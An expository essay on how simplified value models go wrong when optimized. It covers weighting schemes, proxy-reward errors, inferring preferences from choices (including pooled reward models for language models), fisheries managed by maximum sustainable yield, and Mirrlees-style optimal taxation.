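In the 1970s some psychologists, including Howard Wainer, argued that when people rate options on several features, the weights given to those features hardly matter. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) shows when this holds. If two features vary equally and are uncorrelated across the options, and one matters three times as much as the other, equally weighted scores still have a correlation of 0.89 with the true scores. The correlation is even higher if the features tend to rise together.

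But people rarely need a model to choose an option that is good in every way. An admissions committee can easily decide about applicants who have both high test scores and high grades, but it has a harder time with those who have only one. Once the committee sets aside everyone who is worse than another applicant on both counts, the rest lie on a Pareto frontier, where higher test scores mean lower grades. McClelland simulated options spread evenly along a frontier shaped like a quarter circle. When the true weights were 0.75 and 0.25, scores computed with equal weights accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the true scores.

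McClelland points out, though, that the aim is to make a decision, and correlation isn't quite the right measure of that. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, equal weights pick the middle of the quarter circle, which has a true value of 0.71, compared with a best possible value of 0.79. The model ranks the options on the frontier badly, but it still gets 89% of the best value because its choice is on a flat part of the curve. In the example of the three teaching plans, by contrast, a model with a correlation of 0.88 chose the worst plan.

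The two measures can even rank the same sets of weights differently. Suppose the options lie on the quarter circle and the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Scores that count only the more important feature then correlate better with true value than equally weighted scores do. But choosing the option highest on that feature gives a true value of 0.60, while choosing with equal weights gives 0.71, close to the maximum of 0.72.

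McClelland notes that if the frontier curves inward, so that a compromise provides little of either feature, a weighted sum leads to one of the extremes whatever the weights are. This is right if people value the features as a weighted sum. If they would prefer a compromise, changing the weights won't produce one, and the model needs a different form.

#### Small errors that add up

Even a small weight on the wrong thing can lead to bad outcomes if the optimizer can collect the reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that passes through an intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, then must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives the agent a twentieth of the goal's reward for each step in the intermediate state. An agent that maximizes its average proxy reward stays in the intermediate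 state forever.

A charity could make the same mistake. Suppose it raises money to build schools, and each school is worth 100 points but takes a hundred months to build, during which the charity can't raise money. Building schools is worth about 1 point a month. If the charity's value model also gives 5 points for every month of fundraising, the charity will score highest by raising money and never building anything. This is consistent with the 2ε bound, which applies to whatever the optimizer maximizes. An error of 5 points is small compared with the value of a school, but it is five times the average value the charity could produce in a month.

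## Treating people as consistent, rational choosers

So far the school authority has had to guess how much parents value teaching, books and their children's enjoyment. It could instead infer this from the schools parents choose, but it would need a second model of how people's wants lead to their choices. The usual models assume that people have stable preferences covering every option and that their mistakes follow a known pattern. Many also assume that a whole population shares one set of preferences. These assumptions are idealizations, and when they fail, they cause errors in the value model.

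### Where a model of rational choice gets its authority

Economists and philosophers usually use expected utility theory to describe a rational chooser. A person who meets its conditions chooses as if they gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility. *Normative Models and Their Success* (Beck and Jahn, 2021) lists four conditions.

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
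- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B still does so when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.

Real people violate all four conditions. Beck and Jahn distinguish conditions that people have reason to satisfy from those that only make the mathematics easier. They put transitivity in the first group. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with their original option and less money. Beck and Jahn regard completeness and continuity mostly as conveniences, while the status of independence is in dispute.

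A parent may be unable to rank a small school with excellent music against a large one with excellent science. If the parent were indifferent, a free bus pass from one school would be enough to make them choose it, but often it isn't. A utility function can't represent this parent's preferences, because it must either rank one school higher or rate them equally.

Colyvan (2013) argues in *Idealisations in normative models* that many so-called norms of rationality are simplifications made for convenience, like the assumption in physics that fluids can't be compressed. Roussos (2021) makes a similar case in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling* about theories of rational belief, which imply that a rational person is certain of every logical truth. He thinks such a model needs something like the key to a map, so that users know which of its results to take seriously.

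If some conditions are only conveniences, it is unclear why anyone should follow the model's advice. Beck and Jahn first consider treating the model as an argument, whose conclusion holds because its premises do. But continuity is false of most people, so one premise is false. One could reply that it is close enough to the truth, but that means close enough to give good advice, and to judge that, one must already know which advice is good. Robustness analysis has the same problem. If a modeller replaces continuity with preferences that come in discrete steps, some of the advice changes, and the modeller has to know which parts should have stayed the same.

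Beck and Jahn prefer the view that a model extends judgements people already have good reason to hold. In a 2001 experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, participants ranked treatments that would add some years of life for certain against risky ones that might add more or might kill them at once. The researchers used the answers to build an expected utility model of each participant. A participant who firmly agrees with most of what the model implies has some reason to follow it where they are undecided, because what it recommends fits the pattern of their other judgements. Beck and Jahn call this guidance relatively weak. It is likely to be weaker still for the option that scores highest in a long search, since that option may be unlike anything people have judged before.

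### Purified preferences

People's choices often depend on things that seem irrelevant. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12. Those who were given the mug and could sell it back wanted a median of $7.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, so the gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is mistaken.

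Many behavioural economists respond by trying to work out what people would have chosen if they had not made errors. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for instance, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

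Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach assumes there is a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They see no psychological basis for such an agent. In their main example, a man called Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can take whichever is displayed more prominently without breaking any rule of sound reasoning. His choices would then depend on the display just as Joe's do, and purification would not produce a single ranking.

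Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity when a cheaper supplier is available. Their objection applies when nothing outside the person's own judgement determines the right answer.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) defends a version of behavioural welfare economics that does not assume that people have "true preferences". Bernheim thinks people probably weigh up the different sides of an experience only when they have to choose or answer a question. Economists can still set aside choices that rest on a factual misunderstanding. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. An economist can disregard this choice without a theory of her inner self.

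The remaining choices may still conflict, and Bernheim does not try to resolve the conflict. He counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Someone who values a mug at $3.12 in one setting and $7.12 in another is better off with the mug than with $2, and better off with $8 than with the mug. Bernheim's rule does not rank the mug against $5. Because the rule is so cautious, an optimizer may be left with many options for which no alternative counts as better.

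*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently. It defines rationality by how a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of the process that produced them. Purified preferences are the ones the person would have after the smallest changes that make their attitudes consistent, so the definition needs no inner agent. But several different changes may be equally small. Suppose a parent prefers school A to B, B to C and C to A. Reversing any one of these preferences makes the parent consistent, but the parent's top choice becomes A, B or C depending on which one the economist reverses.

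### Turning choices into scores

To get numbers from choices, researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often but not always. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if schools A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a parent chooses A is

*e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

Suppose 73% of parents choose A over B, and 88% choose B over C. The rule implies that A scores about 1 point more than B, and B about 2 points more than C, so it predicts that about 95% of parents would choose A over C. The authority can check this prediction. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of how developers train language models on human judgements.

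Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of choosing an option with value *v* is proportional to *e*^(β*v*), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The rule covers any number of options, and with two options and β = 1 it is the Bradley–Terry rule. The table shows the predicted choices among three schools worth 2, 1 and 0.

| β | School worth 2 | School worth 1 | School worth 0 |
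|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

Choices alone don't separate β from the values. If 73% of parents choose A, the schools could differ by 1 point with a β of 1, or by 2 points with a β of 0.5. This doesn't affect the ranking of the schools, but it matters if the authority wants to compare the gap with something it measured another way.

A more serious limitation is that both rules assume people are most likely to choose the best option. The rules allow for random slips, but they treat a mistake that someone makes most of the time as a preference. A pupil who means to study but watches television on nine evenings out of ten will appear to prefer television by 2.2 points.

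### Preferences or mistakes?

More data on parents' behaviour would not be enough for the authority to learn both their mistakes and their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour. An observer who sees behaviour π must find a pair for which *p*(*R*) = π. For any *R*, there is a planner that produces π.

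Suppose a parent always chooses the nearest school. The parent may want a short journey and choose well, want a long journey and always choose the worst option, or have no preference and choose from habit. All three explanations predict the same choices in every situation, so observing more of the parent's choices cannot rule any of them out. But a planner who wants to please the parent should open a school nearby if the first explanation is true and a distant one if the second is true.

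Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, without further assumptions, some reward function gives an agent at least half of the greatest possible regret, whatever the agent does. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing either one risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, and no strategy can guarantee a lower average.

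When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. A program that describes the parent's behaviour needs only a little extra code to add "and the parent wants exactly this" or "and the parent wants nothing". Reversing both the wants and the planner also takes very little code, so a sensible account of a person is hardly any simpler than its opposite.

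They argue that a sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each human bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences. The claim about length is a conjecture, and it also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

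People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions not learned from behaviour alone, and call these normative assumptions. They may concern which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational. The Boltzmann rule is one, though Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because it ignores systematic biases. Another is Bernheim's assumption that a choice is a better guide when the person understands the options. If a parent chooses the nearest school believing that no bus goes to the other one, and switches on learning that there is a bus, the authority can take the second choice as better evidence of what the parent wants. The two choices don't prove this, since a parent who chooses badly on purpose could behave the same way. But few people would reject the assumption, and it lets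 the authority infer which school the parent prefers.

### How far errors about the chooser spread

Even with reasonable assumptions, the model of the chooser will be somewhat wrong. *Human irrationality (2021)* tests how much this matters by simulating irrational people on random decision problems and in a driving task. Inference was far worse with the Boltzmann rule than with the correct model of the irrationality. In many cases, however, knowing the type of irrationality was enough, even without its exact strength.

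Knowing which bias people have can matter more than knowing its exact strength. Suppose a benefit that arrives next year is worth 3 points, but short-sighted parents give it only half its value when they choose. Their choices then imply a value of 1.5. An authority that allows for short-sightedness, but believes parents count next year at 0.6 of its value, divides 1.5 by 0.6 and gets 2.5. An authority that ignores short-sightedness stays at 1.5, which is further from the true value of 3.

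Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, look for a general relation between error in the model of the chooser and error in the inferred wants. They measure the first by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between actual and assumed behaviour. Their negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. However small the divergence, and whatever the data, there could be a person whose behaviour stays that close to the model in every situation but whose wants are very far from the inferred ones. The squared error in the parameters of the reward function can exceed half its largest possible value.

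The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, much as Cross and colleagues built a catastrophic proxy by adding a narrow spike. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely. They also prove a limit on the error when actual and assumed behaviour both satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. If *c* measures how strongly the condition holds, the expected squared error in the inferred parameters is at most 2/*c* times the average divergence. With *c* = 2 and a divergence of 0.01, the parameters are typically off by no more than about 0.1. Improving the model of the chooser lowers this limit.

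In experiments with simple grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, small divergences did not produce large errors in the inferred rewards, including when the data came from real people. But the condition can fail even in a simple navigation task. The result bounds the error in the inferred rewards, not the regret from optimizing them. Hong and colleagues note that some new environments amplify small errors in a reward function, so we can't bound the regret without knowing something about where the optimizer will act.

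Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude, more pessimistically, that very mild errors in the model of the chooser can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. They object to measuring the error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Suppose two schools are really worth 0.01 and 0. If the authority infers 0 and 0.01, the numbers are close but the ranking is backwards, although choosing the wrong school loses only 0.01 in value. If it infers 1 and 0, the numbers are further off but the ranking is right. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all courses of action the same way. They also criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, and for leaving it unclear when log-concavity holds.

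When a choice is rare, a small error about behaviour can lead to a large error about preferences. Suppose parents dislike a dangerous school so much that, under the Bradley–Terry rule, only one in a million would choose it over a safe one. The true gap is 13.8 points. But one parent in a thousand ticks the wrong box on the form, so the authority infers a gap of 6.9. This makes it wrong about only 0.1% of choices, which it would not notice if it only wanted to predict enrolment. But suppose it considers adding facilities worth 10 points to the dangerous school. By its estimate, the improved school would be 3.1 points better than the safe one, when it would really be 3.8 points worse.

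The authority can also be wrong about which options people had. For example, if it doesn't know that the nearest school was full, it may conclude that parents who sent their children across town like long journeys. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that this mistake can be catastrophic.

### One set of preferences for many people

Liu and colleagues note that people differ in how they judge a language model's answers. A standard reward model still gives each answer a single score. Suppose 70% of parents value school A 1 point more than school B, while 30% value B 4 points more than A, and each parent chooses according to the Bradley–Terry rule. The first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so parents choose A in about 52% of all comparisons. A single model fitted to all the comparisons therefore scores A slightly higher, even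 though parents value B 0.5 points more on average.

If the minority valued B 10 points more, A would still win about 51% of comparisons, but choosing A would now leave the average parent 2.3 points worse off. Parents who already choose B almost every time can't express a stronger preference by choosing it more often. The averages also assume that a point means the same for everyone, which choices can't establish. A parent may choose B every time because they care a great deal or because they rarely make mistakes.

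Pooling can create inconsistency even when every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of parents rank the schools A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores fits this pattern. If the authority asks about all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry rule gives every school the same score. If it never asks parents to compare A with C, the rule puts A first and predicts that 80% of parents would choose A over C, when only a third would. An optimizer's ranking of the schools then depends on which pairs the authority happened to ask about.

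Fitting separate scores for each group would reveal the disagreement. The authority would still have to decide how much each group's preferences should count, which is a question of fairness that it can't settle from the parents' choices.

### Richer descriptions of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers and institutions should stop representing values as preferences. A preference ranking looks the same whether it comes from something a person deeply cares about, an addiction or social pressure. For example, someone may rank work above relationships out of ambition or because others expect it. Purifying preferences can exclude some distorted choices, but it requires outside judgements about what counts as full information or a distorting condition. A ranking also leaves out people's reasons, such as valuing honesty because it makes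 trust possible.

Some developers instead write down principles in ordinary language and rely on an AI system to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues think this is too loose, because the principles can include any text, even political slogans, and vague principles must be revised constantly as new situations arise.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would give an explicit structure to values, social norms and the reasons behind them. Such a model should distinguish lasting values from passing tastes, represent shared values, and apply to new situations. It would restrict what can count as a value without prescribing which values to hold, much as a grammar restricts sentences without prescribing what to say. In one example, an AI health assistant learns that the user wants vitality and joy, and doesn't just aim for the longest possible life. They acknowledge that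 the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

Recording people's reasons could prevent some of the failures that come from optimizing a score. If parents value exam results because they show that pupils understand the subject, the authority has grounds to reject a plan that raises results by drilling old papers. But reasons alone do not rank thousands of plans. To search automatically, the authority would need a measure of understanding and a weight for it relative to everything else parents care about. The measure would be a new proxy, and the parents' reasons may not determine the weight. The authority could avoid both problems by using the reasons only to rule out plans and letting people choose among the rest, but then it would no longer be maximizing a model of value.

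## Fisheries managed by a simple population model

Fisheries managers have used a deliberately simple model to set real catches since the mid-twentieth century. They aimed for the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch a fleet can take every year without depleting the stock (a fish population that managers treat as a unit). They combined a value model, which scored policies by the size of the yearly catch, with a biological model, which predicted what catches a stock could sustain. Both models contained known falsehoods, and how much harm these did depended on the rule managers used to set catches from the models.

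### How the model gives a maximum catch

In the logistic model of population growth, a stock of *N* tonnes grows each year by

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*).

Here *K* is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the environment can support, and *r* is the growth rate when the stock is very small. The stock's growth is a surplus that the fleet can take without shrinking the stock. This surplus is small both when there are few fish to breed and when the stock is near *K*, where the fish compete for food.

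The surplus can also be written as *rK*/4 − (*r*/*K*)(*N* − *K*/2)². The squared term is zero when *N* = *K*/2 and reduces the surplus otherwise, so the surplus is largest, at *rK*/4, when the stock is at half its carrying capacity. If *r* = 0.4 and *K* = 1,000 tonnes, the maximum sustainable yield is 100 tonnes a year from a stock of 500 tonnes.

Tsikliras and Froese (2019), in *Maximum Sustainable Yield*, trace the growth curve to the 1830s and credit Milner Schaefer with turning it into a model of fish catches in 1954. The United States had already made maximum sustainable yield the goal of its high seas policy in January 1949, and soon afterward wrote it into three treaties (Longhurst, *Mismanagement of Marine Fisheries*). The State Department wanted to stop coastal countries from restricting American ships, and Finley and Oreskes (2013), in *Maximum sustained yield*, describe the concept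 as a political tool. This history explains why governments adopted the goal before anyone had tested the model, but it isn't evidence against Schaefer's biology.

Zuboy and Jones (1980), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About MSY and OY*, list seven assumptions behind the model. For example, it assumes that the environment is constant, that the ages of the fish don't matter, and that a day's fishing always catches the same share of the stock. They say that no fishery can meet all seven, but that the model still gives a rough first estimate.

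The usual data can also mislead. Some managers know the total catch but not the total fishing effort, so they estimate effort by dividing the total catch by the catch per boat-day. A low catch rate then produces a high estimate of effort. If managers fit the model to these estimates, they get a curve with a clear peak even when the catches and catch rates are random numbers. Even with good data, the model predicts the maximum best after the fleet has exceeded it.

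### One model, three fishing rules

Suppose managers believe that *K* is 1,000 tonnes when it is really 900. The stock can then replace at most 0.4 × 900/4 = 90 tonnes a year. If the managers allow a fixed catch of 100 tonnes a year, the fleet takes more than the stock can replace, whatever the stock's size. A stock that starts at 500 tonnes disappears in the twenty-fifth year. After ten years it is still nearly 400 tonnes and the fleet is still landing its full 100, so the decline does not show in the catch records.

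Now suppose the managers let the fleet take a fixed fraction of the stock instead. Their model gives a fifth as the best fraction, since a fifth of 500 is 100. A fleet that takes a fraction *h* brings the stock to *K*(1 − *h*/*r*), where growth equals the catch. With the true *K* of 900, the stock settles at 450 and the catch at 90, which is the real maximum. The best fraction is *r*/2 whatever *K* is, so the managers' error in *K* does not reduce the long-run catch.

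The fraction rule depends on *r*. If *r* is really 0.3 and *K* is 1,000, the stock settles at 333 and the catch at 67, not far below the maximum of 75. But if *r* is 0.2 or less, a fleet that takes a fifth of the stock always takes more fish than the stock adds, and the fish eventually disappear. When *r* is exactly 0.2, the decline is slow enough for managers to notice, because a stock of 500 takes fifty years to fall to about 80 and the catch falls with it.

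Managers can also choose how many fish to leave in the sea and let the fleet take only the surplus above that number. *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets* (2024) reports that this rule does better than a catch target in a wide range of models with random variation. The table compares the long-run catch under the three rules, which managers could all derive from the same model.

| True *r* and *K* | Largest sustainable catch | Fixed catch of 100 | Fixed fraction of 0.2 | Leave 500 in the sea |
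|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.4 and 900 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 89 |
| 0.3 and 1,000 | 75 | 0 | 67 | 75 |
| 0.2 and 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Under the last rule, the fleet can't fish at all if *K* is really 500 or less, because the stock never exceeds the target. Managers must also be willing to close the fishery in any year when the stock is too small.

Both of the safer rules require a good estimate of the stock. If managers think there are twice as many fish as there are, a fleet that takes a fifth of the estimated stock takes two-fifths of the real one, which is enough to destroy it when *r* = 0.4.

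Even if managers know *r* and *K* exactly, a fixed catch at the maximum is unsafe. A stock of *K*/2 grows by just enough to replace the catch. If a bad year pushes the stock lower, it grows by less than the catch and keeps shrinking, even after conditions return to normal. QuantEcon's lecture *Fishery Management* adds random variation in growth to the model. Several of the eight simulated stocks with a fixed catch collapsed within 100 years. With constant fishing effort, the catch in this model is a constant fraction of the stock. The stocks then recovered from bad years because the catch fell when the stock did.

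Managers who want a steady catch can set it below the calculated maximum. Longhurst says New Zealand adopted a limit of two-thirds of the maximum in the 1980s. In the example with a true *K* of 900, a stock that started above about 220 would settle at about 680 under a fixed catch of 67.

### Larkin's objections

The best-known attack on MSY is Larkin's *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977). According to Tsikliras and Froese, it criticized the early practice of treating MSY as a target and removing the same catch every year. *The Illusion of MSY* (Kell and Fromentin, 2006) also cites Larkin on the difficulty of maximizing the catch of several species at once, and on the economic and social considerations the concept ignores.

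Fishing rates that look sustainable for each species separately may not be sustainable together, because species eat one another and compete for food. Fishing can change the numbers of one species through its effect on another, as in the Volterra principle. *Possible ecosystem impacts of applying MSY policies from single-species assessment* uses ecosystem models that reproduce how multiple species responded to past fishing. When fleets in these models fish every species at the rate that looks best when that species is considered alone, the ecosystem generally deteriorates badly and top predators disappear.

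Larkin's economic and social objection would apply even if the biological model were perfect, because it concerns the goal of maximizing yield. Zuboy and Jones call MSY strictly biological, since it ignores economic, social and political factors. Suppose each tonne of fish sells for 1 unit of money, and catching each 1% of the stock costs the fleet 4 units. With *r* = 0.4 and *K* = 1,000, maximizing sustainable yield and maximizing profit lead to different policies.

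| Goal | Share of stock taken | Stock | Catch | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest catch | 20% | 500 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Largest profit | 12% | 700 | 84 | 48 | 36 |

The fleet gives up 16% of the catch and earns 80% more profit. It also leaves 200 more tonnes of fish in the sea for seabirds and larger fish to eat, a benefit that neither goal includes. The last few tonnes are expensive to catch because the yield curve is nearly flat at its peak, so a lot of extra fishing adds little.

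Social aims are harder to add. A government that wants to protect jobs this year may allow heavier fishing. Tsikliras and Froese say that some have read international law as permitting this, but reply that overfishing later leads to smaller catches, lower profits and fewer jobs. A government can't use the logistic model to decide how to weigh a fishing town's income now against its income in twenty years.

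### Pauly and Froese's reply

In *MSY needs no epitaph*, Pauly and Froese (2020) argue that Schaefer's concept was sound and that people had misused it. They once thought it too simple, but changed their minds after fitting the model to hundreds of stocks with newer statistical methods.

Pauly and Froese describe one misuse of the model, which is moving the peak of the curve. Some later models include an extra number that lets analysts choose where the peak lies, and agencies in several major countries have used peaks at 30–40% of carrying capacity instead of half. Suppose a stock is at 350 tonnes and its carrying capacity is 1,000 tonnes. Schaefer's model puts the best level at 500 tonnes, so this stock is well below it, but a model with a peak at 300 tonnes makes the same stock look healthy. Pauly and Froese say these alternative shapes have no firm basis in biology.

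Managers have also applied the model to separate populations as if they were one. Orange roughy gather around underwater mountains, and the fish on different mountains don't mix. Suppose ten mountains each support up to 100 tonnes of fish, with *r* = 0.4. A model of the combined stock gives a maximum catch of 100 tonnes a year, but the fish on each mountain can replace at most 10 tonnes a year. If boats take the whole catch from one or two mountains, they wipe out the fish there. Pauly and Froese blame this mistake, together with targets of 30–40% of carrying capacity, for the collapse of many of these populations.

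Pauly and Froese's main proposal is to treat MSY as a limit that managers should stay clear of. If managers aim for exactly the stock size that produces the maximum, the stock will be below that size about half the time, even if they hit the target on average. Pauly and Froese suggest keeping important stocks near 60% of carrying capacity. In the example, a stock of 600 yields 96 tonnes a year, only 4 tonnes less than the maximum.

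In their reply, Pauly and Froese disagree with Larkin less than the two titles suggest, because they don't defend a constant catch at the maximum. They also accept that a fishery can't get the maximum from every species at once, and that the carrying capacities of many stocks have changed radically in recent years. Where conditions have changed, they recommend dividing the data into fairly stable periods and assessing each separately.

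### The anchovy and cod collapses

QuantEcon lists the Peruvian anchovy in the 1970s and the Newfoundland cod in 1992 among the fisheries that collapsed under management based on maximum sustainable yield. Both fleets fished harder than scientists had recommended, so neither collapse is a clean test of the model.

In Peru, scientists had estimated a maximum sustainable yield of about 9.5 million tonnes of anchovy a year, but the fleet landed more than 12 million in 1970. In 1972 a strong El Niño brought warm, nutrient-poor water to the coast. By 1973 the catch was less than a fifth of its 1970 level. Heavy fishing and the El Niño both contributed, and their effects are hard to separate.

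The model assumed a constant environment, which was wrong for these waters. Pauly and Froese cite research showing that the ecosystem off Peru alternates between periods dominated by anchovy and periods dominated by sardine. A maximum catch calculated from good anchovy years may therefore be far too high for bad ones. But the fleet had exceeded even that maximum, so the collapse doesn't show what would have happened if the fleet had followed the advice.

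In the years before the cod collapse off Newfoundland, Canada used a fishing target called F0.1 instead of MSY. F0.1 is the fishing rate at which a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much to the catch from each young fish as it would in an unfished stock. Kell and Fromentin describe it as a more conservative substitute for the MSY rate. But during the 1980s, scientists overestimated the number of cod, partly because they relied on catch rates from commercial boats, which stayed high as the boats concentrated on the remaining fish. The fleet therefore took a much larger share of the stock than the government intended.

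The Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery in 1992. Overfishing was a major cause, though biologists have disagreed about how much unusually cold water contributed. The failure was closer to what happens when managers set the catch as a fraction of a badly estimated stock than to what happens when they set a fixed catch based on the wrong carrying capacity.

Management based on MSY has also helped stocks recover. QuantEcon describes the lingcod off the Pacific coast of the United States, which fleets fished above the MSY rate for nearly three decades. By 1993 the stock had fallen to about 27% of the level that produces the maximum catch. The government declared it overfished in 1999 and cut catches sharply, and by 2004 the stock was above the maximum-catch level. An unusually large number of young fish in 1999 also contributed to the recovery. Showing that a badly depleted stock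 needed less fishing was also an easier use of the model than choosing an exact maximum.

### How managers use the concept now

Managers today rarely use maximum sustainable yield (MSY) as a fixed catch. Tsikliras and Froese explain that managers usually work with the fishing rate that would produce MSY, called F<sub>MSY</sub>, and the stock size that supports it. In 1973, Gulland and Boerema's *Scientific Advice on Catch Levels* had already proposed that the catch for a desired harvesting rate could be a better guide in some complex fisheries.

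The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises European governments, combines a target fishing rate with a minimum stock size. For North Sea cod, *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* (2024) gives a rate of 0.28, meaning the fleet kills about 28% of the average number of fish present during the year. If the breeding stock falls below 97,800 tonnes, the council advises a lower rate. This rule protects a depleted stock more than a fixed rate would, but it still depends on estimates of the stock's size and growth.

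The 1995 United Nations agreement on fish stocks lets countries use the MSY rate as a target while they reduce excessive fishing, and as a limit after that. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* (2024) likewise describes MSY as mainly a source of limits, not a desired harvest rate.

American law has moved in the same direction. The 1976 fisheries act based the "optimum yield" on maximum sustainable yield (MSY) "as modified by" economic, social or ecological factors, which allowed catches above MSY. By 2006 the wording was "as reduced by", so those factors can now only lower the catch.

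## Tax policy drawn from an idealized model of welfare

Fisheries managers maximized a single quantity, the yearly catch. Economists who study optimal taxation try to maximize the well-being of everyone living under a tax system. Their model has produced some advice that governments could use and some that hardly anyone would follow.

### The Mirrlees model

James Mirrlees published the standard model of optimal taxation in 1971. In it, people differ in their ability to earn, and the government wants to take from those with high ability and give to those with low ability. But it can see only income, which depends on effort as well as ability. *Optimal Taxation in Theory and Practice* (Mankiw, Weinzierl and Yagan, 2009) explains that a government that could see ability would charge each person a fixed sum based on it. Nobody could reduce that sum by working less, so it would not discourage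 work as an income tax does.

The government in the model chooses the tax schedule that produces the highest total welfare. An extra dollar adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's, so redistribution raises the total until the loss from people working less outweighs the gain. The basic version covers a single period and assumes that people earn exactly what their work produces and, usually, that everyone has the same tastes.

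Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, would use a theoretical result in policy only if it meets three conditions:

- It depends on an economic mechanism that exists in the real world and matters a great deal to the problem.
- It is reasonably robust to changes in the model's assumptions.
- Governments can implement it, which means that it is not too complex and does not violate very widely held moral views.

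A tax on height fails the last condition. Taller people earn more on average, and nobody can become shorter to avoid tax, so the government can use height to estimate ability without discouraging work. Mankiw and a co-author showed that taxing tall people more heavily is therefore optimal under the standard model. By the same logic, taxes should vary with gender and skin colour. Many people think that those with similar abilities should pay the same tax whatever their fixed characteristics, but the value model omits this principle of fairness.

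### The best top rate

Suppose the top tax bracket starts at $400,000 and the people in it earn $1.2 million on average, roughly the figures for the top 1% of Americans in 2007. If the government raises the top rate by one percentage point and nobody reacts, it collects an extra $8,000 per taxpayer, which is 1% of the $800,000 above the threshold.

But people report less income when they keep less of it. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of each extra dollar that people keep rises by 1%. For example, if the tax rate falls from 50% to 49.5%, people keep 50.5 cents of an extra dollar instead of 50, which is 1% more. If *e* is 0.25, they report 0.25% more income.

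Let τ be the top rate, *z* the threshold and *m* the average income of people above it. A small increase *d* in the rate brings in (*m* − *z*)*d* per taxpayer if nobody reacts. It also reduces the share people keep by a proportion of *d*/(1 − τ). Average income falls by *em* times that proportion, and the government loses τ of each dollar that disappears. Revenue is highest when the gain and the loss are equal:

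*m* − *z* = τ*em*/(1 − τ).

If *a* stands for *m*/(*m* − *z*), this simplifies to

τ = 1/(1 + *ae*).

The number *a* describes how thin the top of the income distribution is. It is low when most of the income in the bracket lies far above the threshold. Here it is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. In American tax returns for 2005, Diamond and Saez found that *a* stayed close to 1.5 for every threshold between $300,000 and $1 million. In a Pareto distribution, likewise, *a* is the same at every threshold.

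With *a* = 1.5 and *e* = 0.25, a mid-range estimate, the best top rate is 1/1.375, or about 73%. The actual American rate was about 42.5%, counting federal, state and sales taxes. At that rate, another percentage point would have cost the government about $2,200 of the $8,000 because people would have reported less income, while at 73% it would cost the whole $8,000.

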